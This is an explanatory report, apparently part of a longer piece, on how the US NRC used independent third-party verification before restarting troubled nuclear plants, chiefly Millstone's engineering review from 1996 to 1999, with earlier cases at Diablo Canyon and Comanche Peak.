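# Independent verification and proof of safety culture before US nuclear restarts

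## What a reactor restart requires, and how outside reviews began

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects the country's civilian reactors. "The Commission", a body of up to five members, heads the agency. Reactors often stop for ordinary reasons, such as refuelling every year or two or the repair of a failed pump. The company that holds the operating licence (the licensee) then restarts them without a special decision from the NRC.

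In a few shutdowns, however, the NRC concluded that the people running the plant had failed, and it kept the reactors off until the licensee showed that both its organization and its equipment were fit to operate. The two fullest cases are Millstone in Connecticut, from 1995 to 1999, and Davis-Besse in Ohio, from 2002 to 2004. Outside firms supplied much of the evidence, including some on workers' attitudes to safety, which are hard to measure. A government that had halted an AI company for management failures would face a similar problem in deciding when to let it resume.

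### A broken part and a broken organization

If a restaurant's refrigerator breaks down, the owner can replace the compressor, have an inspector check the temperature, and reopen the kitchen the same day. But suppose the inspector finds that for months the cooks wrote the right temperature in the logbook without reading the thermometer, and that the one cook who complained lost her shifts. A new compressor then does little to show that the kitchen is safe. The logbook is worthless as proof that the food is safe, nobody knows what else has gone wrong, and the staff have learned not to report faults.

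The NRC depends on a licensee's records in much the same way, because its inspectors can examine only a small part of a plant. To judge any of it, they need to know the plant's *design and licensing basis*, the documented requirements and commitments that its equipment and procedures must meet. This includes a long safety analysis report, which the licensee must keep up to date. *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3* (Callan, 1998), a paper written for the Commission by the agency's executive director for operations, reports that Millstone's troubles with the NRC came to a head when inspectors found refuelling practices at Unit 1 that did not match that unit's safety analysis report. Where the documents and the plant disagree, a pump that runs well today may still be unsuitable for an accident.

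Licensees also need a *corrective action program*, a system for recording problems, finding their causes, fixing them and checking the fixes. Criterion XVI of the NRC's quality-assurance rules (10 CFR Part 50, Appendix B) requires licensees to promptly identify and correct any condition that harms quality. For significant conditions, they must also find the cause and act to prevent a recurrence. A recurring fault is therefore evidence about the organization, even if mechanics repair it every time.

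These rules and inspections are changing. In 2026 the Commission reduced its team inspections of corrective action programs to once every three years and cut the team from four inspectors to two, as the law firm Morgan Lewis reported in *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The NRC has also proposed a streamlined alternative to Appendix B, which the American Nuclear Society describes in *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp*. As of July, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) listed 29 December 2026 as the expected date of the final rule.

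*Safety culture* means the shared values and behaviour that determine how much weight an organization gives safety relative to its other goals. A *safety-conscious work environment* is one part of it. The NRC's *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight* (1996), one of two orders the agency issued at Millstone that year, describes an environment in which employees feel free to take concerns to their managers or the NRC without fear of retaliation, and managers promptly review those concerns, rank them by their importance for safety, resolve them and report back. The two terms are not interchangeable, because a company could meet that description and still put production first. An *employee concerns program* is a channel outside the line of management through which workers can raise concerns and have them investigated. It does little good if workers stay silent because they have seen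 a colleague punished for using it. The industry calls this silence a *chilling effect*.

### What binds the licensee

The NRC's tools for keeping a reactor shut differ widely in legal force. A *confirmatory action letter* records what a licensee has agreed to do, which may include shutting down voluntarily and not restarting without NRC approval. Under the NRC's *Enforcement Manual* (2024), these commitments are not legally binding, but the licensee is legally required to tell the agency if it understands them differently, if it cannot keep to the schedule, and when it has finished.

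The letter still has force because staff are meant to use it only for matters serious enough that a refusal would probably lead to an order. If the licensee breaks its commitments, the NRC can turn them into binding requirements. According to older NRC guidance, staff may see no need to draw up a legal requirement at the outset when the situation is moving fast and the licensee already agrees.

The Enforcement Manual tells staff to choose an order instead of a confirmatory action letter when the licensee will not agree, its integrity is in doubt, or it might not keep its promises. A company whose management has failed may well meet those criteria. Yet Davis-Besse stayed shut for two years under a confirmatory action letter, while a special panel oversaw it under an internal NRC procedure, Manual Chapter 0350. The NRC (2026) has since revised the Enforcement Policy on which the manual is based,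 effective 27 February. The revised policy updates the definition of a confirmatory action letter, according to the NRC's *Enforcement Manual Change Notice* (2026).

A *demand for information* requires the licensee to reply in writing and under oath, normally within 20 or 30 days. For reactors, the NRC issues these demands under 10 CFR 2.204 and 10 CFR 50.54(f). In the manual's model wording, the NRC asks the licensee to explain "why the NRC can have confidence" in whatever is at issue, so the company has to persuade the agency. The demand does not itself require repairs, but a licensee that fails to reply can expect the agency to consider an order.

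The NRC used 50.54(f) letters first at Millstone. On 13 December 1995 the agency required the licensee to report, before restarting Unit 1, what it had done to make sure it would run the unit according to its licence, the regulations and the safety analysis report. Letters about Units 2 and 3 followed in March and April 1996.

An *order* is fully binding, and the NRC can use one to modify, suspend or revoke a licence. Because an order alters legal rights, the licensee and anyone else it harms may ask for a hearing. The second Millstone order, of 24 October 1996, gave them 20 days to ask. Before any of the three units could restart, the order required a plan for handling employees' safety concerns and an outside organization, acceptable to the NRC, to oversee that plan. The NRC had already moved Millstone to Category 3 of its "watch list" of troubled plants in June 1996. Callan explained that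 plants in this category could resume operation only with the Commission's authorization.

### Three layers of checking

At Millstone, the NRC set up three layers of checks. The licensee first reviewed its own plant and organization. An outside verifier then tested whether the licensee had found and fixed the problems. The NRC inspected samples of both parties' work. The outside check on engineering was the Independent Corrective Action Verification Program (ICAVP), which the NRC had ordered in August 1996. A separate firm checked how the licensee treated its employees.

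Each layer of review makes up for a weakness in the one below it. Only the licensee has the staff and records to go through a whole plant, but its word is in doubt. An outside firm can take a fresh look, although at Millstone the licensee chose and paid the firm, and the NRC only approved the choice. The NRC has authority and no commercial stake, but it has too few inspectors to repeat the work.

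One layer of review can also depend on another. In judging how Millstone handled employee concerns, the NRC staff relied "considerably," in Callan's word, on the outside firm's findings, and used their own reviews of the licensee partly to test whether the firm was doing its job. This is a sensible use of scarce inspectors, but the NRC could miss any problem that the firm's method missed unless its own sample happened to include it.

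The staff more directly reviewed the list of repairs that the licensee wanted to put off until after restart. They read at least a one-line description of every item, questioned whether the list was complete and accurate, and made the licensee correct its process. They concluded that the items it had wrongly included would have had no substantive effect on safety.

### Diablo Canyon and the question of who sees the draft

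The NRC had faced most of the difficulties of outside verification more than a decade earlier, at a plant that had never run. On 22 September 1981 it licensed Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) to load fuel into Unit 1 at Diablo Canyon, on the California coast, and to test the reactor at up to 5% of full power. Six days later PG&E reported that engineers had mistakenly used a drawing of Unit 2, which is a mirror image of Unit 1, to calculate how equipment, piping and supports in part of Unit 1's containment building would behave in an earthquake.

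PG&E put off loading the fuel. In October NRC inspectors found that the company had not imposed the federal quality-assurance rules on contractors doing this kind of work until late 1977 or early 1978, and that it had conducted much of its business with its seismic contractor informally. PG&E could easily replace one wrong drawing, but it was harder to establish how many other errors the same loose controls had let through. On 19 November the Commission suspended the licence and required an independent design verification program before reinstatement, according to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report related to the operation of Diablo Canyon* (1983). The order covered earthquake-related contract work from before June 1978. In a letter the same day, NRC staff required a second phase, covering other contract work and PG&E's own design, before the plant could operate at full power.

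By that time PG&E had a reviewer at work. Around the day it reported the error, it had asked the engineer Robert L. Cloud to search for others. At a meeting on 3 November, Harold Denton, who ran the NRC's reactor office, asked how PG&E would keep the review independent when it commented on the draft report. Bruce Norton, PG&E's outside counsel, answered that the company did not have the report either and that the NRC could see it first if it liked. He added, "I frankly resent the implication that Dr. Cloud is not an independent reviewer."

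Cloud's firm had in fact sent PG&E drafts on 21 October, 26 October and 6 November. PG&E engineers commented on all three before the NRC received a fourth version on 18 November. The NRC learned from two members of Congress about the earlier drafts and PG&E's comments, and in December it sent investigators to take sworn testimony from 25 people.

According to the NRC's *Special Investigation* (1982), six PG&E employees at the November meeting had known about the drafts. Two of them recognized that statements made there were misleading but did not tell their supervisors or the NRC. Norton testified that he had not known about the drafts until December, and accepted that his statements were inaccurate and possibly misleading.

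It is less clear whether PG&E distorted the findings. Its engineers testified that they wanted only accuracy and completeness, and one gave a fair example. The draft stated that reviewers had found no sign that PG&E passed design information to equipment suppliers for the plant's seawater intake. This looked damaging because the explanation was on the next page. PG&E had qualified the relevant pump itself, so it had nothing to pass on.

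The investigators nonetheless judged that some comments were meant to make passages less critical of the company. All five of Cloud's staff who had worked on the drafts denied being pressured to accept PG&E's changes. One of them confirmed that some comments amounted to requests for changes but testified that none had influenced his findings. His testimony is probably the most useful because he had left the firm by then. The investigators left it to a second phase to compare the versions and establish whether any change was unjustified.

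The NRC was partly at fault. Both companies considered it normal for a client to read a consultant's draft, and neither PG&E nor the agency had told Cloud otherwise. There is a good case for letting a company correct factual errors, but a regulator that sees only the finished report cannot tell whether changes to the draft corrected errors or softened criticism.

### The rules that followed

In February 1982, NRC chairman Nunzio Palladino told two congressmen how the agency would judge the verifiers. Competence came first, followed by independence, which meant an objective technical judgement from people who had not worked on the activities they would review. The NRC approved Teledyne Engineering Services to manage the program. Under Teledyne, Cloud's firm would review the earthquake design, R. F. Reedy would review quality assurance, and Stone & Webster would review the rest. Cloud kept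 his role but no longer reported only to PG&E.

Teledyne wrote a procedure for contacts with PG&E, and the NRC added its own requirements. The verifiers had to keep a summary of any telephone call in which they passed substantive information or conclusions to PG&E's project. They had to announce meetings on such matters to the NRC and to the other parties in the licensing case, the Governor of California and a group of opponents of the plant. Those parties could attend the meetings and comment on the choice of firms.

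NRC inspectors reviewed conflict-of-interest statements and held confidential interviews, covering more than three-quarters of the employees at the three firms they examined. They found that three Reedy employees had worked recently or extensively at Bechtel, the engineering company that had joined PG&E's project in March 1982. After further interviews, the inspectors cleared the three because they had no continuing financial interest.

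The argument continued despite the rules. The opponents' lawyer complained about a meeting on 14 June 1983 that no NRC staff had attended. The staff had observed most meetings themselves, but for this one they had to rely solely on the participants' accounts, which they requested from both sides. They acknowledged that PG&E's project might have pressed its views improperly, but concluded that the verifiers had not been swayed.

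The verification itself began with samples. Outside engineers took a structure or system and worked through its drawings, specifications and calculations. For the part of the review that did not concern earthquakes they started with three systems: the backup supply of feedwater, the control room's ventilation, and the safety-related part of the 4,160-volt electrical network. Whenever something seemed not to meet the licensing criteria they opened a file and put the concern to PG&E. If it proved valid, they graded it:

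| Class | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | Design criteria or operating limits exceeded; the plant or its operating procedures must change |
| B | Criteria or limits exceeded on paper; more realistic calculations or a retest can resolve it |
| C | Incorrect engineering or installation, but within criteria and limits |
| D | No effect on safety-related equipment |

By 30 June 1983 the verifiers had opened 321 files. Each file recorded a concern, and some concerns turned out not to be problems once PG&E supplied more information, so the count is a poor measure of how bad the design was. PG&E's response is a better sign. Early in 1982, partly because of the first findings, it stopped checking samples of the earthquake design and set out to review all of it, for every safety-related structure, system and component. The sample had revealed enough problems to justify a full review, which only the licensee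 could carry out. The outside firms then checked that review.

PG&E maintained that it had controlled the work in line with the rules as people understood them at the time, and that critics were judging a plant from the late 1960s and early 1970s by the documentation standards of 1982. Opponents of the licence argued that firms in the verification program had done safety-related design work at Diablo Canyon, and that nobody had verified that work. The Commission allowed PG&E to load fuel in November 1983 and granted a full-power licence a year later.

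### Peach Bottom and Comanche Peak

On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered Philadelphia Electric to shut Peach Bottom, a two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania, after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. To restart the plant, the company had to show that it could supervise its own control room. Repairs could not resolve the problem, because no accident or equipment failure had prompted the order.

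The most damaging outside judgement came from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the utilities had founded after the Three Mile Island accident to police one another's standards. It blamed corporate management, and the company's president and chairman both left in 1988. That August the NRC proposed a fine of $1.25 million. The NRC let the first unit restart in the spring of 1989, two years after the order, and the second later that year.

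Comanche Peak, in Texas, was still under construction in December 1983, when the licensing board, the panel of NRC judges hearing the case, found that Texas Utilities had not shown that its quality assurance for design was adequate. Here too the parties fought over how close the company and its outside reviewer, Cygna, could be. The board wanted no undocumented conversations about findings. It expected the reviewer to work from documents and hardware, written answers to written questions, and transcribed meetings open to all parties. Opponents of the licence complained that Cygna had given the company lists of documents the day before Cygna's staff came to review them.

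After an NRC technical team reported further faults in 1984, Texas Utilities set up the Comanche Peak Response Team to investigate them, find their root causes and check whether the same causes had led to faults elsewhere in the plant. Outside specialists led much of this work, but it was the company's program, so the internal and outside reviews were partly merged. The inquiry grew, as it had at Diablo Canyon, and became a revalidation of the plant's safety-related design. The NRC issued a full-power licence for the first unit in April 1990.

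The NRC's October 1996 order for Millstone set rules in advance for the reviewers' independence and reporting, which nobody had done with Cloud. It required that no member of the outside organization had taken any direct part in the activities under review, and that the organization send its findings to the NRC and the licensee at the same time.

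## The engineering check at Millstone, 1995 to 1999

Outside engineers came to Millstone because its owner, Northeast Utilities, could not show that its reactors matched their design records. The company had shut all three within five months, each for a different immediate reason. It stopped Unit 1 on 4 November 1995 for a planned refuelling, and the unit then stayed shut because its refuelling practices did not match its safety analysis report. An allegation about the spent fuel pool had prompted the NRC's inquiry. The company shut Unit 2 on 20 February 1996 after concluding that debris could plug valves in the high-pressure safety injection system, which forces water into the reactor after a leak. Both of the system's redundant halves, or *trains*, had this weakness. It shut Unit 3 on 30 March because isolation valves serving a backup feedwater pump did not meet NRC requirements.

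*Millstone Restart Review Process* (Taylor, 1997) gave the Commission this chronology and the staff's plan for overseeing the recovery. Taylor preceded Callan as the agency's executive director for operations. A year and a half later, *Remaining Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station, Unit 3* (Callan, 1998) described another fault the company found soon after the March shutdown. Stress calculations for the pipes that spray water inside the containment building after an accident had not properly accounted for design temperatures. Both that error and the faulty valves had existed since Unit 3 began operating.

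In February 1996 a company team blamed the many inaccuracies in Unit 1's safety analysis report on a breakdown in *configuration management*, the work of keeping a plant, its drawings and its procedures in agreement as all three change. The team acknowledged that Unit 3 might have the same problem, and NRC inspectors confirmed in March and April that it did. They found errors in some of Unit 3's design documents, correct design requirements that the company had not carried into its procedures and equipment, and some inadequate engineering and modifications. By July the company had listed 1,187 discrepancies at Unit 3 and decided that it had to fix 597 of them before restart.

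As the NRC lost confidence in Millstone, it gave the plant worse ratings on its watch list. In January 1996 it put Millstone in Category 2, for plants whose weaknesses called for extra attention until the licensee showed a period of better performance. In June it moved all three units to Category 3, for plants with weaknesses serious enough to keep them shut. To leave Category 3, a licensee had to show that it had both set up and carried out its improvement programs.

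### The order of 14 August 1996

On 12 August 1996 NRC staff told the company at a public meeting that they wanted an independent check of its repairs to the design records. The company agreed in a letter the next day, and on 14 August the NRC turned the company's commitments into a confirmatory order. The order took effect immediately (NRC, 1996).

For the engineering check at Millstone, the company had to hire engineers who were independent of it and of the firms that had designed the units. The NRC had to approve the engineers and their plan, and be satisfied with the completed check before restart. For each system they selected, the engineers had to examine every modification since the unit's first licence and compare the plant as it stood with its design and licensing basis. They also had to check whether the operating, maintenance and test procedures reflected those requirements, review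 test results, and assess the company's corrections.

The order addressed the problem of drafts that had embarrassed PG&E at Diablo Canyon by requiring the engineers to send findings to the NRC and the company at the same time. The company then had to reply to the NRC in writing, accept or dispute the reasons for each finding, and keep reporting until it had finished the corrections.

### The company's own review

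The company's own review of Unit 3, which the ICAVP would test, covered 88 systems that the company had classed as safety-related, risk-significant, or both. The company estimated the effort at about 700,000 person-hours, or roughly 350 years of full-time work for one person. By April 1998 the review had led to 223 plant modifications, 491 changes to the safety analysis report, 195 procedure changes and 141 formal event reports to the NRC.

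The company's engineers reviewed the inputs, assumptions and method of a calculation and judged whether the result was reasonable, without redoing every sum. This let them concentrate on errors that could affect safety, but it left many small mistakes for the outside firm to find.

The two reviews overlapped. The contractor began on 27 May 1997, when the company had finished looking for problems in half of the most important systems, and the company declared the search complete on 17 July. Until then, *Audit Plan for Independent Corrective Action Verification Program (ICAVP)* (Raheja, Duerio and colleagues, 1997) restricted what the contractor's reviewers could do. If they needed to examine a system that the company had not finished, they had to stop, leave a placeholder in their records and tell nobody outside the contractor's firm, so the company got no hints about where to look.

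### Approving the contractor

On 18 December 1996 the company proposed Sargent & Lundy, an engineering firm in Chicago, for Unit 3. The NRC staff examined the firm's competence and independence together, because few firms outside the nuclear industry could review a reactor's design, and those inside it depended on utilities for their income. The NRC (1997) called its compromise between the two a "practical standard of independence" when it approved Parsons Power Group, the contractor for Unit 2.

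Under this standard the firm could own no stake in the licensee and have no current work at the unit under review. The NRC staff also looked at the firm's past work and its pension and savings plans. Senior executives of the firm and the licensee had to swear that the firm was financially independent. The staff interviewed every proposed reviewer, including those who joined later. Each reviewer filled in a form about past jobs, investments and relatives working for the licensee, the reactor's supplier or its designer. Reviewers also had to state on the form whether anyone had promised them a reward that depended on the position they took.

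The NRC barred Sargent & Lundy from seismic reviews at Units 1 and 3 because of the firm's earlier seismic work, and accepted Parsons to do them instead. Callan describes a narrower exclusion at Unit 3, covering only how equipment not built to withstand earthquakes might affect safety equipment that was. Sargent & Lundy got conditional approval in April 1997 and final approval on 1 August, two months after starting work.

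Parsons could not take or seek other work from Northeast Utilities during the check, or seek any for 12 months afterwards. The ban removed the most immediate temptation to please the client, although the firm could still hope for contracts after it ended. Past income is another measure of dependence. Parsons had earned about $5 million from Northeast Utilities in ten years, only $460,000 of it for nuclear work, while its parent company took in about $1.5 billion a year.

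Sargent & Lundy also worked for the NRC. Under a contract that began in October 1996, the firm supplied five specialists to inspect the designs of other reactors, for more than $1.4 million over two years. Connecticut's Nuclear Energy Advisory Council, which advised the governor, the legislature and nearby towns, asked about the contract, and the NRC (1997) sent it a copy. The contract is some evidence of the firm's competence, but it also meant that the NRC was judging the independence of a supplier it relied on for similar work.

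Local residents objected more broadly to letting the licensee choose and pay the verifier. The NRC answered that the licensee should pay because it was responsible for the plant, and that supervision would keep the review objective.

NRC staff monitored every contact between the firm and the company except administrative ones. The firm did most of its work away from Millstone, and its technical reviewers had little direct contact with company staff. The firm and the company exchanged most questions and answers in writing. Members of the advisory council could attend meetings and join conference calls. An NRC coordinator worked full-time at the site, partly to watch the firm's engineers when they walked through the plant.

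Callan called the exchange of technical information under these rules "time consuming and inefficient", because the contractor often had to write again to explain what it wanted or what an answer had left out. A telephone call between two engineers might have settled some of these questions in minutes, but outsiders could not have checked what they said.

The NRC staff also asked the contractor, Parsons, how its reviewers could press a dissenting view outside their normal chain of command. They asked because of Millstone's record with employees who raised concerns, which a separate firm, Little Harbor Consultants, was checking.

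### Choosing which systems to examine

The staff considered having the contractor repeat a statistical sample of the 88 reviews, and nobody proposed repeating them all. Taylor reported that it would take 59 systems to be 95% sure that 95% of the systems had no defects. That figure comes from the formula for a very large population. If 5% of the systems are faulty, a random sample of 59 misses every faulty one with probability 0.95^59, or just under 5%. In a plant with only 88 systems, a sample of 39 would be enough to catch at least one faulty system with 95% confidence if five or more were faulty.

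The staff thought that even the formula's basic assumption was a poor fit. It treats systems as interchangeable, but one of Unit 3's systems only started the diesel generators, while another distributed electricity to vital equipment throughout the plant. The staff also thought that reviewing 59 of the 88 systems would cost more than was justified. They settled on four groups of related systems, which contained 15 systems in total. Taylor noted that outside design reviews before a plant's first licence had typically covered only one to three.

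Checking 15 of the 88 systems could reveal a generally careless review, but would probably miss an isolated mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that the company's review had left a serious fault in each of 10 systems, and that the contractor chose its 15 purely at random and found every fault in the systems it examined. The chance that it would miss all 10 faulty systems is 78/88 × 77/87 × … × 64/74, or about 14%. The chance of missing every faulty system would be about 5% if there were 15 of them and 83% if there were only one.

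The 14% chance of missing all ten faulty systems rests on the generous assumption that the contractor would notice the fault in any faulty system it examined. If it had only an even chance of noticing each one, the chance of missing all ten would rise to about 40%.

The systems were not chosen at random, so these percentages do not apply directly to Millstone. On 3 June 1997 the NRC itself named two groups: the service water system, and the sprays that cool the containment building together with their water tank. It gave most weight to each system's importance for risk, but also favoured systems that were complex, that the company had often modified or that had a history of trouble.

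The advisory council arranged the rest of the selection. The NRC had formed nine groups from 24 systems, and a subcommittee of the council agreed that all nine were reasonable candidates. At a public meeting on the evening of 17 July, the day the company declared its search for problems complete, members of the public drew two groups at random. One was the emergency diesel generators with their supporting systems, and the other was a set of ventilation and leakage-control systems. The two groups supplied 11 of the 15 systems.

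Choosing systems deliberately improves the chance of finding faults where they would do the most harm, if the NRC judged those places correctly. A clean result in the most complicated and most altered systems is also encouraging about simpler ones. But it gives no measurable confidence about the other 73 systems, and a company that could guess the NRC's choices could have taken special care over the systems it expected to be chosen. The public draw guarded against this because the company could not know which of the nine groups would be drawn. However, the draw took two groups from a shortlist, and systems in one group often share designers, equipment and mistakes. Eleven systems chosen this way therefore give less information about the rest of the plant than 11 drawn separately would.

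### Three ways through the plant

The contractor's plan had three tiers. In Tier 1, engineers traced each of the 15 systems from its original requirements through calculations, drawings and modifications to the installed equipment and operating procedures. The industry calls this a *vertical slice*. The engineers also checked the points where these systems depended on 51 others. If a pump needed cool air, for example, they checked that the ventilation design provided it but did not verify the whole ventilation system.

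Tier 2 started from the accidents analysed in the safety analysis report. Engineers identified the essential assumptions in those analyses for 22 systems, such as that a pump will start from rest and deliver a certain flow, and looked for a test or calculation that supported each one. Only a few of the 22 were among the 15 systems. Tier 2 was shallower than the review of those 15 and did not cover features such as pipe supports.

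In Tier 3 the contractor examined 11 ways in which the company could change the plant or its documents outside its main process for design changes, such as revising a procedure, replacing a part or adjusting the setting at which an instrument acts. For each, it checked the current rules and selected past changes from every five-year period since the plant received its operating licence, about 300 changes in all. It chose them from systems outside Tier 1 to cover more of the plant. This tier gave the best evidence on whether the company's drawings would stay correct once fixed, because a careless revision process can introduce new errors.

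About 100 people worked on the check over the year, with about 75 working at any one time. They reviewed about 1,500 calculations, 2,600 drawings, 690 procedures and 2,000 maintenance orders. The firm put the total effort at about 160,000 person-hours.

### The life of a discrepancy report

Any reviewer at Sargent & Lundy who suspected a mismatch could open a discrepancy report. The firm's managers and a committee of four senior staff then examined it. The firm had to issue even the reports it rejected as invalid, a safeguard against suppressing awkward findings. The firm sent every report to the NRC and the company at the same time, with a copy to the advisory council, and posted it on a public website two business days later. NRC inspectors who visited the firm's offices in 1997 found that reviewers opened reports without hesitation, and saw no sign that managers tried to hold them back.

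If the firm judged a report valid, it gave it one of four levels and the company had to reply. The NRC had defined the levels by July 1997, after a finding by its own inspector general and complaints from the council and the public. In January 1998 it explained how each level might lead it to widen the check:

| Level | Does the system meet its design and licensing basis? | Could it still do its job? | Likely NRC response |
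|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | Add one or more systems to the check |
| 2 | No | One of its redundant trains could not | Look for similar faults in other systems |
| 3 | No | Yes | Widen the check only if the company's corrections are ineffective or it has not dealt with a pattern of faults |
| 4 | Yes; the error is minor | Yes | Widen the check only if an uncorrected pattern casts doubt on the design and licensing basis |

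Members of the public had asked for automatic triggers, so that certain findings would always expand the review. The NRC refused, saying design reviews were too complex for fixed thresholds. This let the agency use its judgement, but also left it free to explain away a bad result.

After reading the company's reply, the contractor could ask for more information or close the report. It closed some reports because the new information showed that nothing was wrong, and others because the company had already found the problem. It closed a report as *confirmed* only when both sides agreed that the discrepancy was new and agreed on how serious it was, and the company had made the corrections needed to restore the design or licensing basis. A report they agreed on stayed *pending* until the company made those corrections. If they could not agree, the report went to the NRC as *unresolved*.

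Soon after defining the levels, the staff told the contractor, Sargent & Lundy, to go back over the reports it had already issued. They also made it reissue as valid some reports that it had dismissed as minor editorial errors. The utility had to correct every breach of the design or licensing basis before restart, but could leave most Level 4 items until the end of the next refuelling outage.

### What the contractor found at Unit 3

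By 21 May 1998, Sargent & Lundy had issued 1,100 reports and rejected 126 of them as invalid. Of the 974 valid reports, 241 described no discrepancy, 98 repeated problems the company already knew about, and 598 were confirmed or pending. The firm had not yet settled the other 37. Of the 598, none were at Level 1 or 2, 18 were at Level 3, and 580 were at Level 4. The firm's final count at Level 3 was 22.

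The absence of serious findings is good evidence that the company's review worked, at least for the 15 systems. It does not show that Unit 3 had been in good condition in 1996, because the contractor was looking for problems that remained after the company had dealt with the ones it found. The company had already found, for example, that pumps in the recirculation spray system might not have enough pressure at their inlets after a major leak.

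About 40% of the reports at Levels 3 and 4 concerned calculations. Few of the mistakes changed a result, but together they showed poor control and careless checking. The contractor also warned that two of the company's equipment databases contained so many errors and omissions that engineers should be wary of using them for design. It recommended improving the databases, but the company did not have to act on the contractor's recommendations before restart.

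The public draw turned out to be useful, because half of the 18 Level 3 reports concerned groups that were chosen by lot and that the NRC had not picked itself. Eight were about the ventilation group and one was about the diesel generators. Another five concerned the two groups that the NRC had picked, and the other four lay outside all the groups. The numbers are small, and a Level 3 fault in a ventilation fan may matter less than one in a cooling pump.

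Callan's staff accepted that similar faults probably remained in systems that nobody had sampled. Because the review was large and its findings were minor, they expected any such faults to be minor too.

### What the NRC's inspectors added

NRC inspectors spent about 12,000 hours on their own checks at Unit 3. Some checks repeated parts of the contractor's work. Others covered areas outside the contractor's sample, to find out whether the company's review was as good there. In August and September 1997, a six-person team examined the charging system, which pumps water into the reactor's cooling circuit. The contractor did not have to review that system in depth.

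The team found that air could be trapped in spray piping that stays dry until an accident. When the system started, that air might reach the charging and safety injection pumps, which would be needed to keep the reactor cool. A pump that takes in too much air stops moving water, a failure called *air binding*. The company later convinced the NRC that the trapped air would not have stopped the systems from working, so the staff ranked the finding with the contractor's Level 3 reports. But the company should have identified the question in its own review, and had not.

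The company then had a six-person team look for similar problems in about 25 systems that would operate after a small leak from the reactor. The work took eight weeks and led to 14 new problem reports, 12 of which the company had to close before restart. The NRC counted this as equivalent to widening the ICAVP. In a separate case, however, the company missed the real cause of air binding in another set of pumps, which move boric acid, and its corrections failed.

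Inspectors later found other gaps. The company acknowledged that its review had not covered the administrative requirements in the technical specifications (the operating limits attached to the plant's licence). Inspectors also found errors in its estimates of radiation doses after an accident. Several times they asked Sargent & Lundy to look further into a subject, and the extra reviews found nothing more.

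Callan listed 28 NRC findings at Unit 3 that the staff considered equivalent to Level 3. The contractor reported 18 at Level 3 after working more than ten times the hours. The comparison is partly unfair to the contractor, which had to record hundreds of trivial errors and check corrections as well as look for new faults, while inspectors could go straight to likely trouble. Some of the inspectors' findings were also breaches of procedure rather than design faults. Even so, the contractor's Level 3 reports clearly did not cover everything the company had missed.

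The contractor's paper review missed one failure, which was found only in a test. To solve the problem with the inlet pressure of the spray pumps, the company decided to reduce the pumps' flow by fitting a plate with a narrow opening in each discharge pipe. It put the plate immediately before a flexible metal joint, an arrangement it knew was unusual. The reactor's manufacturer, Westinghouse, analysed the flow and predicted almost no harmful bubbling. Sargent & Lundy relied on that analysis and knew the company would test the result.

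During those tests the company's vibration engineers became uneasy because they could see the joints moving sideways as well as along the pipe. The joints met the supplier's limits, but those limits covered only movement along the pipe. The engineers asked for better criteria, which arrived in time for the test of the fourth and last pump, and that pump failed to meet them. When workers opened the piping to move the plate, they found the joints' inner liners had come loose and pieces had broken off and washed downstream. The tests had run at about 2,700 gallons a minute, well above the 2,200 that Westinghouse had analysed.

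The company replaced the joints with rigid pipe and checked about 195 other modifications from the shutdown for the same causes. The NRC asked Sargent & Lundy to review the new design. The staff took the episode as a sign that the company's engineers now questioned what they saw, which is fair, since they had challenged a formally acceptable result. The episode also shows a limit of design verification, because a reviewer who accepts someone else's analysis can miss the same problems it missed.

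### Unit 2

The program at Unit 2, an older plant, followed the same plan with a different contractor. Travers (1999) reported the results in *Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station, Unit 2*. Travers had run the NRC's special office for Millstone and had since succeeded Callan as executive director.

| | Unit 3 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor | Sargent & Lundy | Parsons |
| Contractor's hours | about 160,000 | about 223,500 |
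| NRC inspection hours | about 12,000 | about 9,500 |
| Systems in the company's own review | 88 | 63 |
| Systems in Tier 1 | 15 | 11 |
| Systems in Tier 2 | 22 | 56 |
| Change processes in Tier 3 | 11 | 14 |
| Confirmed Level 1 or 2 reports | 0 | 0 |
| Level 3 reports | 22 | 75 |
| Level 4 reports | 580 (at 21 May 1998) | 521 |

Parsons found more than three times as many Level 3 discrepancies as Sargent & Lundy. Travers gave two explanations. First, Unit 2's older design and licensing basis was less clearly defined, and where it was ambiguous, Parsons usually took the stricter reading and the company agreed. Second, about 20 of the reports fell in areas that the company had already marked as troublesome but had not finished searching. Parsons found those faults before the company did, so they counted as new.

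Without those 20 reports the total would still have been 55, two and a half times the figure for Unit 3. Stricter readings may explain some of the difference, but Parsons also found weaknesses in the company's methods. The company had not made sure that the assumptions in its accident analyses matched the plant as built or its operating procedures. It had also not kept electrical cables and circuits as far apart as the design required to prevent a fault in one from disabling another. The company had found the cable problem itself and was still correcting it.

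Parsons initially graded two reports at Level 1, and the company disputed both. *Status Report on the Continuing Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station* (Travers, 1998) described the two problems. In one, water might leak into the underground tank that supplied fuel to the emergency diesel generators and disable both generators. In the other, the ventilation system lacked a backup for dampers meant to seal off a building after an accident. The NRC ruled that the fuel tank conformed to the plant's licensing basis, so the leak could not be a Level 1 finding. By April 1999, NRC staff had settled in the company's favour two disputes over the licensing basis that the company and Parsons could not resolve.

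The ruling on the fuel tank may have been correct, but it shows how much the levels depended on what the licence required. A hazard that the original licence had allowed did not count as a discrepancy, however serious its consequences. The company changed its procedures anyway to prevent automatic transfers from the tank in bad weather.

The NRC also had the contractor check a smaller share of the company's corrections at Unit 2 than at Unit 3. Sargent & Lundy had reviewed the corrections for every confirmed Level 3 report at Unit 3. At Unit 2, Parsons reviewed the corrections for 30 of the 75 confirmed Level 3 reports, and NRC inspectors reviewed the other 45 and a sample of Parsons' work.

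Inspectors found a mistake in a system that Parsons had examined in depth. Both Parsons and the company had missed it. A note interpreting the plant's operating limits would have allowed operators to close the only path for backup feedwater to one of the two steam generators for 72 hours, and the company had not properly evaluated this. The NRC judged the safety significance to be low. The company and Parsons both went back over the notes, and the company found a similar problem with the handling of new fuel.

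In July 1998, a few weeks after the Commission voted to let Unit 3 restart, Northeast Utilities told the NRC that it would close Unit 1 permanently for economic reasons. The NRC therefore never had to decide how a third check would have compared with the other two.

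## The check on how Millstone treated employees who raised concerns, 1996 to 1999

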